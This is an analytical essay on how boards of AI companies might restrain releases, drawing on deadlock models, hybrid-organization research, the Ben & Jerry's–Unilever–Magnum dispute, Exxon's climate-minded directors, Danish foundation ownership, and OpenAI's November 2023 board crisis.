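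In an earlier version of the paper, Donaldson, Piacentino and Malenko pointed out that a chief executive might appoint directors who are biased against him in order to divide the board and protect his job. If an AI company's chief executive adds a few pro-safety directors to a board that leans the other way, the appointments may only make it harder for the directors to agree on his successor, even if outsiders take them as evidence that he accepts restraint.

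### What happens to a model when directors can't agree

In Donaldson and colleagues' model, deadlock doesn't depend on what happens when a vote fails. But when a board decides about a particular AI model, that default can determine the outcome. Suppose eight directors are considering a release. One rule requires a majority to approve it, while another lets the company go ahead unless a majority votes to stop it.

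| Directors who favor delay | If the board must approve the release | If the board must stop the release |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 8 | Released | Released |
| 4 of 8 | Held back | Released |
| 5 of 8 | Held back | Held back |

The default matters more for a divided board than for a like-minded one, because the two rules differ only when the vote is tied, and ties can be common on a divided board. If each of the eight directors were equally likely to vote either way, independently of the others, the company would hold the model back 64% of the time under the first rule and 36% under the second. If all eight always voted together, but were still equally likely to go either way, the figure would be 50% under both.

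The default also matters when the board doesn't vote. Directors may be unable to meet in time, or may want more information before they decide. If the default is to wait, executives who want to release the model have to answer the directors' questions first, whereas if the default is to release, the launch goes ahead even if a director is still waiting for answers.

At OpenAI and Anthropic, the usual default is to release, since executives normally decide and directors who object have to intervene. The default is reversed at Anthropic when the case for going ahead rests heavily on marginal risk. The board and the trust must then give their approval, so a failure to agree should hold the model back. (Anthropic also has a procedure for breaking ties on its board.)

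Making delay the default has drawbacks too. A new model may be safer than the one customers already use, and a deadlocked board would leave them with the old one. Half the board could also hold back every model, however safe, until the other half gave in on something unrelated.

Directors may fight over which policy is the default. Donaldson and colleagues contrast their model with work by Dziuda and Loeper (2016) on political gridlock, in which an existing policy stays in force unless the voters agree to change it. Voters then reject policies they would like for now, because they fear being stuck with them. A pro-acceleration director might oppose a safeguard he thinks is sensible this year if his colleagues could later block its removal. A pro-safety director might refuse a reasonable exception for the same reason. An expiry date would help in both cases, because the old rule would return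 without another vote.

Adding a mediocre third option can also keep a bad policy from staying in place, as Austen-Smith and colleagues (2019) found when they extended Dziuda and Loeper's model. For an AI company, this option might be a release to a small group of vetted customers, which neither camp much likes but both may prefer to the alternative.

### Evidence on politically divided boards

Researchers have tested some of these ideas by using political donations to estimate directors' opinions, and their results seem at first to conflict. *Corporate boards' political ideology diversity and firm performance* (Kim, Pantzalis and Park, 2013) found that companies with ideologically diverse boards performed better, and that outside directors seemed to monitor management better when their views differed from management's. *Two Essays on Politics and Finance* (Kim, 2013) found that executives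 at companies with such boards also had less control over the company's political spending.

Hoang, Ngo and Zhang (2025), in *Polarized corporate boards*, found that political division made boards less effective. When directors' views were further apart, the chief executive was less likely to be dismissed for poor results, and the company adjusted its investment less in response to new opportunities. In an earlier draft covering 1996 to 2014, the link between poor returns and dismissal was about half as strong when division was one standard deviation above average. But the researchers could match only about 11% of directors to a donation, and they treated the rest as politically neutral.

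These results may be compatible, because Kim and colleagues measured how far apart the opinions of insiders, outside directors and the chief executive were, while Hoang and colleagues measured how widely opinions varied across the whole board. A chief executive may have most to fear from directors who disagree with him but agree with one another. No one has tested this for opinions about AI, which are hard to infer from party donations.

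Hoang and colleagues also found that directors whose politics were far from their colleagues' were more likely to leave, so boards became more uniform over time. Fos, Jiang and Nie, in *A Diverse View on Board Diversity*, studied 5,453 American companies from 2000 to 2021. After excluding directors who left for a seat at a larger company, they found that those in the political minority were no more likely to leave than other directors. It is therefore unclear whether a lone dissenter on an AI company's board would be likely to stay.

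Fos and colleagues also found that boards whose directors differed more in experience and skills did better during the market crash at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Such differences may improve discussion without dividing a board into camps. A former aviation regulator and a cryptographer might be equally willing to delay a profitable model, but they would probably ask different questions about its test results because they learned about risk in different fields.

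## Directors chosen to protect a social mission: evidence from hybrid organizations

Organizations chose directors for their commitment to a cause long before AI companies did. Many are hybrid organizations, which pursue both a social mission and commercial income. Examples include lenders to the poor, businesses that employ the long-term unemployed, and Ben & Jerry's, an ice cream maker whose independent directors have twice sued its owner. Researchers who study hybrids worry especially about mission drift, in which an organization's conduct gradually shifts away from its stated mission, usually towards income.

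### How researchers measure mission drift

A microfinance lender makes small loans to people whom ordinary banks turn away. A $200 loan takes nearly as much staff time as a $2,000 one and, at the same interest rate, earns a tenth of the interest. A lender that wants more income therefore has a reason to seek richer customers. Researchers can't easily observe how poor a lender's customers are, but they can usually find its average loan size. They often divide this by the country's average income and treat a rise as a sign of mission drift.

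In *Microfinance Mission Drift?*, Mersland and Strøm (2010) looked for such a rise among 379 lenders in 74 countries over 11 years. They found that the average loan size had not grown across the industry, although it tended to grow when a lender's profits or costs rose.

Loan size can be misleading, however. Suppose a lender has 10,000 poor customers who borrow $200 each. If it adds 1,000 shopkeepers who borrow $2,000 each, its average loan rises to about $364, even though it still serves all of its poor customers. It may also be using its profit on the shopkeepers to reach more poor people. Armendáriz and Szafarz (2011) made this point in *On Mission Drift in Microfinance Institutions*. They also noted that lenders commonly offer larger loans to customers who have repaid earlier ones.

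A lender can also abandon its mission while its loans stay small, so average loan size is an incomplete measure of whether it has kept to that mission. Compartamos, a Mexican lender that began as a nonprofit, was charging customers more than 80% interest a year when it sold shares to the public in 2007. Critics saw this as a betrayal of the poor, while defenders said high profits would attract the money to serve many more of them.

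Outsiders have the same problem with AI companies. If a company cuts its safety testing from eight weeks to three, it may have drifted from its mission, or it may have found a way to run the same tests faster. Another company might keep testing for eight weeks but pay less attention to the results. Someone inside the company has to judge which is happening, and that is one reason to want directors who care about the mission.

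### Choosing people for the mission, for business skill, or for both

*Building Sustainable Hybrid Organizations* (Battilana and Dorado, 2010) compares two Bolivian microfinance lenders that took opposite approaches to hiring in the 1990s. Banco Solidario (BancoSol) hired experienced people from both banking and social work, hoping to combine their strengths. The two groups disagreed about how to do the job, and the conflict held BancoSol back. Caja Los Andes mostly hired recent graduates with little work experience and trained them in its own methods. It had less conflict and grew more steadily, and BancoSol later moved closer to its approach.

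Battilana and Dorado concluded that a new kind of hybrid organization needs a shared identity that balances its two aims, and that hiring and training are the most important early ways to build that identity. On this evidence, choosing some people for the mission and others for business skill can be worse than choosing people for neither and training them in both.

But the study covered only two lenders and was mainly about their staff. Although hiring new graduates as loan officers worked, an AI company can't fill its board with them, because directors need enough experience to question a chief executive. A director who learned everything she knew about AI risk from the company would probably also judge that risk as its managers do, which could make her less useful as a check on them.

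Ebrahim, Battilana and Mair (2014), in *The governance of social enterprises*, distinguished hybrids whose customers are also the people they mean to help, such as microfinance lenders, from hybrids that sell to one group in order to help another. A borrower who dislikes a lender can sometimes go elsewhere, and the lender loses income. When a hybrid's customers are not the people it means to help, the people it means to help bring in no money, so managers have less reason to notice when they neglect those people. Ebrahim and colleagues argued that the board has to set priorities between earning income and serving the mission, and keep the organization from drifting away from the mission. They thought special legal forms could give only limited help.

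By this classification, an AI company with a safety mission belongs mostly to the second kind. Its customers pay for capable models, but an accident could hurt people who have never bought anything from it. Those people can't pressure the company by ceasing to buy from it, so it may notice their interests only if its directors bring them up. Ebrahim and colleagues offered a theory and did not test whether an organization drifts less from its mission when its board has more mission-minded members.

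Pache, Battilana and Spencer studied the boards of businesses that employ people who struggle to find other work. In an early version of the study, *Keeping an Eye on Two Goals* (2018), they found that boards with a mixture of social and commercial representatives were more likely to have crises that distracted everyone from both aims. Boards could avoid such crises if the two groups had a stable division of decision-making rights and ways of learning to understand one another.

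In the next version, *Managing Attentional Challenges in Social Enterprises* (2019), one group held most of the decision rights on the boards that kept both aims in view, but it took the other group's perspective into account. The published paper, *An Integrative Model of Hybrid Governance* (2023), describes how boards can encourage this. They can work to narrow the gap between members with different backgrounds ("enculturation") and improve communication between the board and senior managers ("bridging").

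This fits Donaldson and colleagues' finding that boards divided into equal camps can become deadlocked. But if the pro-safety directors are always the minority, their colleagues may listen carefully to them and still release the model. The business these boards ran also had less at stake than an AI company, where one release can be worth billions of dollars.

Battilana and Pache later applied their research to AI in *Strengthening Hybrid Board Governance*, a Stanford Social Innovation Review article written in light of OpenAI's crisis. They argued that hybrids can work and that the members of an effective board should together represent both the social and the commercial side. But a company can appoint such a board for appearances. Mair, Mayer and Lutz (2015) examined how social enterprises govern themselves and suspected that some adopt a hybrid form for symbolic reasons.

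### The board that Unilever accepted at Ben & Jerry's

Ben & Jerry's is the best-documented case of a company whose owner promised to leave its social mission to an independent board. Fried and Reiter named the risk they see in OpenAI and Anthropic after Ben & Jerry's. Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded the company in Vermont in 1978, and the consumer goods company Unilever bought it in 2000. The founders said at the time that they would have preferred to stay independent, according to Food Online (2000).

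The merger agreement became public when Ben Cohen filed a copy with a court (Cohen 2022, *Declaration of Ben Cohen*). It set up an 11-person board of the chief executive, one director named by Unilever, two named by the investment firm Meadowbrook Lane, and seven independent directors. The first independent directors were existing board members who wanted to stay, plus anyone they chose to fill the remaining seats. Unilever ensured before the new board existed that open opponents of the sale would not sit on it, because existing members lost their place if they had refused to sell their shares to Unilever, publicly disparaged the deal or tried to stop it.

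After that, the independent directors chose their own successors. Directors served one-year terms, and each year Unilever had to elect the candidates whom a majority of the independent directors named for the independent seats. Unilever could remove an independent director only if a majority of the independent directors asked for it in writing.

The agreement divided authority over the company as follows.

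| Matter | Who decided |
|---|---|
| Social mission | The board had "primary responsibility" |
| New products, product standards, marketing and use of the trademark | The chief executive, but the board could block a decision it reasonably found inconsistent with the integrity of the brand |
| Annual business plan | Unilever, if the board and the chief executive could not agree with it |
| Hiring, pay and dismissal of the chief executive | Unilever, after consulting a committee of the board in good faith |
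| Finance, operations and anything else | Unilever |

The board could therefore block a flavor or an advertisement but couldn't choose the person who ran the company. Unilever also controlled any budget the board had. The agreement required yearly charitable contributions of at least $1.1 million, rising with inflation and sales, and the board decided how to divide them. But after ten years, Unilever could stop contributing if it reasonably found the work of the company's charity, the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, unacceptable.

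Unilever's agreement with Ben & Jerry's gave two named directors, Jeffrey Furman and Henry Morgan, the right to enforce clauses on matters such as employees' benefits, the living wage and the company's presence in Vermont. This was narrower than the right described in news reports in 2000, which said that two directors could sue at Unilever's expense to protect the social mission. Any director could also challenge a wrongful removal, but the agreement gave no director a right to enforce the clauses that gave the board its authority over the social mission. Apart from Unilever's own subsidiaries, only Ben & Jerry's itself could enforce those clauses, and Unilever appointed its chief executive.

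The founders' side apparently thought the arrangement would last. In their *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026), Ben & Jerry's Foundation and the independent directors quote Ronald Soiefer, then a lawyer for Unilever, as saying, "It isn't like Unilever can run out the clock."

### From ingredients to Gaza

For about two decades the board seems to have had some influence. The independent directors say they prevented the closure of a Vermont factory, resisted cheaper ingredients and adopted standards that excluded genetically modified ones. This is their own account, but Unilever has had little reason to publicize its concessions. The directors also say that Unilever now promotes some of the programs it once resisted. If so, the mission in those cases turned out to be good for the brand, or at least not very expensive.

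In 2021 the board voted to stop selling ice cream in Israeli settlements in the occupied West Bank. The directors say that Unilever's representative voted in favor, but the decision angered some of Unilever's investors. In 2022 Unilever sold the rights to the brand in Israel to the local distributor, which kept selling in the settlements. Unilever argued that it could make the sale because the agreement put it in charge of financial and operational matters. The independent directors sued, arguing that the sale violated their authority over the mission and the trademark. The two sides settled that December. The directors say that Unilever agreed to respect the board's authority and to pay millions of dollars to human rights groups and Palestinian farmers.

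In 2022, Unilever got around the board by selling the part of the business to which the board's decision applied, without having to outvote or remove any directors. An AI company's owners could do something similar by licensing a model to another company after the board had refused to release it, unless the board's authority also covered licensing.

In November 2024 the directors sued again. They alleged that Unilever had blocked four statements about Gaza within about six months. The first called for a ceasefire, and the directors said Unilever had threatened to dismantle the board and sue its members over it. They later alleged that an executive had also blocked a message for Donald Trump's inauguration, on subjects such as healthcare and the minimum wage, because it mentioned Trump. Unilever denied censoring the company.

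It isn't clear from the original mission statement who was right. The statement describes the mission as "progressive, nonpartisan" and commits the company to nonviolent ways of achieving peace. A call for a ceasefire fits that commitment well, but criticizing one president is harder to reconcile with being nonpartisan. The agreement also let the mission evolve, as long as it stayed consistent with its history. An AI company's promise to benefit humanity leaves at least as much room for disagreement, since directors may differ over whether it requires delay or speed.

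### The chief executive who worked with the board

Dave Stever started at Ben & Jerry's as a tour guide and became its chief executive more than thirty years later. The independent directors say that Unilever executives repeatedly threatened him for cooperating with them. In February 2024, by their account, Peter ter Kulve, who ran Unilever's ice cream business, told him to "fix your board" or lose his job. A year later, another executive allegedly advised him to "limit the board access to management to show you are controlling them."

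If that account is accurate, Unilever used its power over Ben & Jerry's chief executive to control what the directors knew. He was apparently willing to share information with them, but Unilever, his employer, wanted him to stop. In Adams and Ferreira's model, by contrast, the chief executive withholds information because he fears what a strict board might do with it.

On March 3, 2025, Unilever told the board that it intended to replace Stever as chief executive and gave the directors four days to respond. The directors called this a breach of the agreement, saying that Unilever had been considering the change for months and had refused to give them the material they needed for a proper consultation. Unilever says that Stever resigned voluntarily, as Stempel (2026) reported in *Judge narrows Ben & Jerry's lawsuit accusing Unilever of silencing social activism*. Even on the directors' version,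 the agreement gave them only a right to be consulted, so a better consultation might have delayed the change but couldn't have prevented it.

### How Magnum replaced the independent directors

Unilever turned its ice cream business into a separate company, Magnum, on December 6, 2025, with ter Kulve as chief executive. The independent directors say Magnum had assured investors that the separation would not change how Ben & Jerry's was governed. But between December 12 and 15, Magnum introduced eligibility rules that limited directors to nine years, including years already served, and required them to accept a new code of conduct. The directors say the code would have given Magnum control over their personal phones and social media devices.

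The nine-year limit disqualified the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, and two other directors. The directors had also chosen Chris Miller, who used to run the company's social mission work, to join the board. According to their filing, ter Kulve called his appointment "excellent news," but days later Magnum applied the new rules retroactively to keep him out. *Ben & Jerry's Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) reported that six of the eight board members had stepped down by late January 2026, and that the remaining two had links to Magnum or Unilever.

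Magnum says its changes were "wholly aligned with the merger agreement and standard corporate governance," according to ARY News' *Ben & Jerry's Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company*. Limits on directors' terms are common in Europe, and the merger agreement required every director to follow Unilever's code of conduct. Ter Kulve had also objected to Mittal's long service well before the separation, writing to her in January 2024 that more than ten years as chair was "outside any good practice anyway," though he added that resigning would free her to pursue her "political agenda."

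In court papers filed in September 2026, Magnum also accused Mittal herself of abusive and discriminatory behavior, of appointing friends to the board over independent candidates, and of channeling about $350,000 from the Ben & Jerry's Foundation to the Oakland Institute, a nonprofit she founded. Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026) also reports her lawyer's reply that Magnum was trying to intimidate her for speaking up for Palestinian rights.

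The independent directors had already answered many of these charges in a 26-page letter unanimously rejecting a request to remove Mittal (Ben & Jerry's Independent Board, 2025). They argued that the foundation was a separate organization, that Unilever had funded it for 24 years without asking for an audit, and that Unilever had previously called some of the same accusations slander. They also said that Unilever had offered Mittal a prominent role at a well-funded nonprofit if she resigned and the board dropped its lawsuit, though Magnum's side gives a different account of that conversation.

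No court has decided which account of Mittal's conduct is true. If Magnum is right, the case shows a danger of letting directors choose their own successors, because only her colleagues could ask for her removal, and she had helped choose some of them. If the directors are right, Magnum gathered accusations to remove someone it disliked for her views. Protection from removal would inevitably apply in both situations, and the agreement provided no neutral person to determine which one had occurred.

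The lawsuit has gone mostly in Magnum's favor. On August 21, 2026, Judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the ten claims and part of an eighth. He found that under the agreement's "plain meaning" the independent directors and the foundation couldn't sue on the company's behalf. Most of the dismissed claims were about how Ben & Jerry's operates, including the alleged censorship. He let the directors challenge the new eligibility rules for board seats and pursue two claims over missed payments.

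The remaining dispute over the seats depends on whether disqualifying a director counts as removing her. The directors argue that it does, because otherwise Unilever's promise not to remove them would mean nothing. Magnum argues that it lawfully changed the company's bylaws. If Magnum wins, any AI company that protects its directors from dismissal will also need to control who can change directors' qualifications.

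### Three new directors with similar views

Five days after the ruling, Ben & Jerry's announced three new independent directors, Nora Benavidez, Michael McAfee and Eva Schulte. They have decades of experience in areas such as civil rights, social justice and free speech, according to *Ben & Jerry's adds three board members to boost social mission* (Mirza, 2026). Anyone comparing their careers with those of the directors they replaced might conclude that the social mission was as safe as before.

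Cohen thinks the company added them improperly and that Magnum is undermining the mission. A spokesperson replied that the appointments followed the merger agreement and that the company remains committed to progressive values (Wells-Spackman, 2026, *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*). Under the agreement, a majority of the independent directors names candidates for the independent seats, which is little help once all of those seats are empty.

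The new directors' past work doesn't show whether they would defy Magnum over a statement it wanted to block. They may well be independent-minded, but they have just seen what happened to their predecessors. People judging a board often confuse what its members believe with who appointed them, and these appointments show the difference.

The company has also said it plans to replace the Ben & Jerry's Foundation. In July 2026, the foundation warned that it might be unable to continue without the money it said Magnum had cut off. Magnum said it was "firmly committed" to funding the foundation (Harvey, 2026, *Ben & Jerry's Foundation says operations at risk unless funding restored*). The surviving claims, Magnum's counterclaims and a separate defamation suit by Mittal were still before the courts in September.

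By then, lawyers who advise on company sales were asking whether the structure had ever been built to last, as Daily Journal reported in *When 'mission protection' meets M&A reality* (2026). It lasted more than twenty years, longer than any company has been building advanced AI under a safety framework. The independent directors held a majority of the seats for much of that time and agreed with one another about the mission. They were weak because Unilever controlled the chief executive, the money and, as sole shareholder, the company's rules. Removing them mainly meant facing lawsuits and bad publicity. Unilever tolerated the board while its decisions did the parent company little harm, and acted against it when they began to anger investors.

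### Three climate-minded directors at ExxonMobil

Shareholders can also put mission-minded directors on a board against management's wishes. In 2021 Engine No. 1, a small investment firm that owned about 0.02% of the oil company ExxonMobil, nominated four candidates for its 12-member board. Exxon opposed them, but large investors, including BlackRock and Vanguard, supported some of them, and three won seats. The new directors were Gregory Goff, who had run an oil refining company; Kaisa Hietala, who had built up a renewable fuels business at the Finnish refiner Neste; and Alexander Karsner, who had been in charge of renewable energy at the US Department of Energy.

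Engine No. 1 complained that Exxon had earned poor returns for years, had no serious plan for a world that used less oil, and had no independent directors with successful experience elsewhere in the energy industry. It wanted more discipline about expensive oil projects and more attention to cleaner energy, and presented both as ways to protect shareholders' money. Many environmentalists hoped that the new directors would go further and turn Exxon away from oil.

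At first Exxon's policy moved in that direction. In early 2021, before the vote, it planned to spend $3 billion on lower-emission projects by 2025. That November it raised the figure to $15 billion over six years, and in January 2022 it announced an ambition to reach net-zero emissions from its own operations by 2050. The ambition did not cover the much larger emissions from customers burning its fuel.

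Exxon also expanded in oil and gas. In 2023 it agreed to buy Pioneer Natural Resources, a large American oil producer, for about $60 billion. Exxon had produced the equivalent of about 3.7 million barrels a day in 2021, and by the end of 2024 it planned to produce 5.4 million by 2030. In January 2024, it sued two investment groups to keep a proposal for faster emission cuts off the ballot at its annual meeting. Its planned lower-emission spending kept growing, to as much as $30 billion for 2025 to 2030, but in December 2025 it cut this to about $20 billion.

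The three directors' effect is hard to determine. They were a quarter of the board, so their colleagues could outvote them on any decision, but they may have supported the expansion themselves, and boards rarely publish their votes. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 pushed up energy prices and made oil far more profitable than it had looked when they were elected. A director who had joined to improve Exxon's long-term returns could reasonably have changed her mind about new oil projects. Exxon might also have spent less on cleaner energy without the three.

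The investors who elected these directors had supported cleaner energy partly because they expected it to be profitable. Once oil became more profitable, the directors had no majority on the board, and no group of voters clearly wanted them to give up profit. A pro-safety director elected by ordinary shareholders to an AI company's board could be in the same position. Investors might support her while they feared lawsuits and regulation, then lose interest when a rival's risky model began to make money.

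### Foundations that own companies

A founder who doesn't want to depend on shareholders' changing opinions can give control of the company to a foundation. This is common in Denmark, where foundations control the brewer Carlsberg, the shipping company Maersk and the drug maker Novo Nordisk. The founder gives up the shares permanently. The foundation's board often chooses its own new members, and it must follow the purpose in the foundation's charter. A government authority supervises the foundation and can dismiss board members who seriously neglect their duties, whereas Ben & Jerry's independent directors had no comparable supervisor.

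*Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen, Børsting and Kuhn, 2018) found that Danish foundation-owned companies changed owners less often, replaced their managers less often, borrowed less and survived longer than other companies. Earlier research by Thomsen and Caspar Rose found that listed companies controlled by foundations performed at least as well as others. This surprised economists who expected managers to become lazy without an owner who wanted the profits.

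Some of these foundation-owned companies might have survived under any owner, because a founder is more likely to leave a foundation a healthy company than a failing one. Low turnover among managers can mean either patience or weak supervision. A company that survives for a century has not necessarily kept its social promises, since many of these foundations' charters make the company's own success one of their purposes.

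In *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms*, Hansmann and Thomsen (2021) found that foundation-owned companies tended to perform better when the foundation kept some distance from management, for instance by having different people on its board. Foundation directors who also run the company may find it hard to judge their own decisions, and may come to see whatever is good for the company as good for the foundation.

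Novo Nordisk shows how quickly a foundation can act. The Novo Nordisk Foundation owns about 28% of the company's shares but controls about 77% of the votes. By 2025 Novo Nordisk, which makes the obesity drug Wegovy, was losing ground to its American rival Eli Lilly. That May, it announced that its chief executive would leave, and the foundation's chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, began attending the company's board meetings as an observer.

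In October the company's chair, Helge Lund, and six other independent directors announced they would step down. They had wanted to add a few people with new skills and otherwise keep the board as it was, but the foundation wanted broader changes. Sørensen said the board had been too slow to recognize how the American market was changing. At a special shareholders' meeting on November 14, less than four weeks after the announcement, the foundation used its votes to install a new board with Sørensen as chair.

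Novo Nordisk's directors and the foundation disagreed about how to compete, and the foundation wanted faster change. Neither side was defending a social mission against the pursuit of profit. Lund and his colleagues met the usual tests of independence, but this did not protect them from an owner with most of the votes. The OpenAI Foundation has the same kind of power over OpenAI's commercial company.

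A foundation could use that power to support directors who delayed a dangerous product, or to replace directors who refused to. It could also replace directors for delaying the product, or support those who refused to, especially if it depended on the company's profits to pay for its charitable work. Sørensen had been Novo Nordisk's chief executive for 16 years before he led the foundation. After the November meeting he chaired both boards, so anyone who wanted the foundation to restrain the company would have had to persuade the company's own chair.

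## OpenAI in 2023: a board dismisses its chief executive and is replaced

In November 2023, the charity that controlled OpenAI had at least as much legal power over the business as the Novo Nordisk Foundation has over Novo Nordisk. Its board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive on Friday, November 17. By Tuesday night he had agreed to return, and three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him were leaving the board.

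### Six directors and their views on AI

OpenAI's founders set it up as a charity in 2015. It created a commercial arm in 2019 to raise money for computing power, but the charity's board kept control. The directors chose new directors themselves, and a majority could dismiss the chief executive at any time. Investors had no vote on either decision, and OpenAI advised them to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation." Even Microsoft, by far the largest investor, had no seat on the board.

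Three of the six directors were founders who worked at the company: Altman; Greg Brockman, its president, who chaired the board; and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist. The other three came from outside. Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora, and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur, had joined the board in 2018. Helen Toner, who worked on AI policy at Georgetown University, had joined in 2021.

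Toner's seat came closest to being filled by ideological screening. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker worried about AI risk, promised OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and its head, Holden Karnofsky, joined the board as part of the arrangement. He left in 2021, and Toner, who had once worked at Open Philanthropy, joined later that year.

Many commentators blamed the dismissal on effective altruism, a movement to which Open Philanthropy had close ties and in which McCauley had also been active. But two of the four votes for dismissal came from Sutskever and D'Angelo, who had no prominent role in the movement, and Toner's and McCauley's affiliations do not show why they voted as they did.

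The directors' public statements about AI risk don't separate the two sides either. In May 2023, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever published a joint article calling for an international agency to oversee the most powerful AI systems. Altman and Sutskever also signed a statement that month comparing the risk of extinction from AI with the risks of pandemics and nuclear war. Someone choosing directors who were "concerned about AI" could have picked either man, yet Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman six months later.

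### How empty seats made the dismissal possible

At the start of 2023 the board had nine members, so a majority was five. Three members left during the year: Reid Hoffman, an early investor who had started a rival AI company; Shivon Zilis, an executive close to Elon Musk; and Will Hurd, a former congressman who ran for president. With six members left, a majority was four. Sutskever later testified that he had considered proposing Altman's removal for at least a year, but had thought it impossible while most directors were clearly friendly with Altman.

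That testimony comes from a lawsuit by Musk, who helped found OpenAI and accused its leaders of abandoning their charitable purpose. *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026) quotes from the evidence that the court unsealed before the trial. Toner testified that the board considered four AI safety researchers for its empty seats, Dan Hendrycks, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt and Ajeya Cotra. Altman generally proposed people with more experience of commercial startups, and Toner said he contributed significantly to a deadlock over adding a safety specialist.

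Both sides had good reason to care who got the seats. Adding two people loyal to Altman would have brought the board to eight members, so four votes would no longer have been a majority. Donaldson and colleagues' model predicts this kind of deadlock, in which directors block each other's candidates because they are thinking about later votes.

According to Toner, Altman also suggested in April 2023 that D'Angelo leave the board because of a conflict of interest, since Quora had a product that gave customers access to several companies' AI models. The directors had already agreed that a conflict was serious enough for a director to leave only if the director was closely involved with a company training its own advanced models, which Quora was not doing. Toner suspected that Altman and Brockman wanted D'Angelo gone because he had begun to supervise the company more actively.

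That October, Toner co-wrote an academic paper about how governments and companies can make their intentions on AI believable. It compared Anthropic's approach to safety favorably with OpenAI's. Toner says Altman then lied to other directors to get her off the board (Fortune, 2024). McCauley says Altman falsely claimed she had said that Toner should obviously leave. Sutskever thought it close to inappropriate for a director to publish such a paper, and at one point he supported removing Toner. This episode doesn't settle whether Toner's opinions about AI risk counted against her, because people could have objected only to a director praising a competitor in public.

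### What the directors said they had not been told

Toner said she learned about the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 from screenshots on Twitter. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026) reports that she wasn't surprised, because she was used to the board knowing little. Zilis, who was still a director then, testified that the whole board had been extremely concerned about the launch. She was a witness for Musk, but her testimony suggests that the directors who later dismissed Altman weren't the only ones concerned.

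The board also didn't know at first that Altman owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invested in young AI companies. D'Angelo began asking about it after other investors questioned him at a dinner. Altman's ownership mattered because he counted as an independent director on the basis that he had no financial interest in OpenAI.

Other complaints concerned a safety board that OpenAI ran jointly with Microsoft to review new products. In late 2022, Altman told the directors that it had approved three somewhat controversial additions to GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model. Toner later found that it had approved only one, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarizes a book by the journalist Keach Hagey. McCauley said Altman had failed to mention a test of GPT-4 in India that went ahead without the joint board's review. She also accused him of falsely saying that the company's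 lawyers thought a later version, GPT-4 Turbo, didn't need a review.

The directors got much of their information from two of Altman's senior colleagues. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, gave Sutskever screenshots and other material, which he turned into a 52-page memo for the outside directors. This is one way around the problem in Adams and Ferreira's model, where a chief executive keeps information from a strict board. But the directors depended on Murati and Sutskever to be right and to stand by what they had said. Sutskever later admitted that he hadn't checked the stories with most of the people they concerned, and that he didn't know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through a safety review.

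### From the dismissal to the settlement

On November 16, Toner, McCauley, D'Angelo and Sutskever signed the document that dismissed Altman and made Murati interim chief executive. They announced the decision the next day, saying only that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board. They also removed Brockman as chair, and he resigned from the company within hours.

By Saturday, investors were pressing for Altman's return. That weekend the directors briefly discussed a merger in which Anthropic's leaders would have taken over OpenAI. Sutskever opposed the idea, and practical obstacles soon ended the talks. He described a meeting at which OpenAI's executives told the board that the company would be destroyed without Altman, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. By his account, Toner replied that allowing the company to be destroyed would be consistent with the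 mission. A charity set up to benefit humanity could in principle fulfil its purpose by letting its business collapse, but her answer was unlikely to reassure OpenAI's employees.

On Sunday, Murati and other executives urged the directors to resign. Fortune (2023) reported that the directors had agreed in principle to step down but wouldn't do so formally while they vetted possible successors. Altman wanted prominent technology executives on a new board. Financial News' *Sam Altman not returning as CEO of OpenAI* (2023) reports that the existing board rejected his terms. That night the board hired Emmett Shear, former head of the video-streaming site Twitch, as another interim chief executive.

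Within hours, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI group at Microsoft. By the end of Monday, 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to join them unless the board resigned and brought Altman back, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Murati signed first, and Sutskever signed too. *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In* recounts that even Shear threatened to leave unless the directors gave him evidence of wrongdoing by Altman.

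Late on Tuesday, the two sides agreed that Altman would return as chief executive and that a new board would consist of D'Angelo; Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce; and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever gave up their seats. As concessions to the old board, Altman and Brockman did not get their seats back at first, and Altman accepted an outside investigation.

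### Why legal power was not enough

No shareholder could vote the directors out, which made them almost impossible to remove directly. But Altman's supporters didn't need to remove them if they could take the business somewhere else and leave the board in charge of very little.

Microsoft made that threat believable. Without its offer, several hundred people would have had to find new jobs separately, and many might have stayed. Microsoft also supplied OpenAI's computing power and had extensive rights to use OpenAI's technology, so the employees could have continued much of their work at Microsoft. Zilis testified that Nadella had described Microsoft at the time as "below them, above them, around them."

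Employees also had a great deal of money at stake. The investment firm Thrive Capital had been about to lead a purchase of their shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the sale would fall through if the company collapsed. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, estimated in texts to Altman and Nadella that compensating employees for all their shares would cost $25 billion, or $29 billion including Sutskever's. The lower figure averages more than $30 million per employee, though some held far more than others.

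People probably signed the letter for reasons besides money. Many admired Altman, and the board had told them almost nothing about why it dismissed him. Nobody knows how many would have left, because signing carries little risk when nearly all of one's colleagues have signed too. The directors could have found out only by risking the whole company.

By Tuesday they faced roughly this choice.

| | If the directors held out | If they settled |
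|---|---|---|
| Altman | Runs an AI group at Microsoft | Runs OpenAI, at first without a seat on its board |
| Most employees | Probably follow him | Stay at OpenAI |
| The charity's board | Keeps its members but loses most of what it oversees | Still controls the company, with mostly new members |
| Complaints about Altman | The board has no authority over him | An outside law firm investigates |

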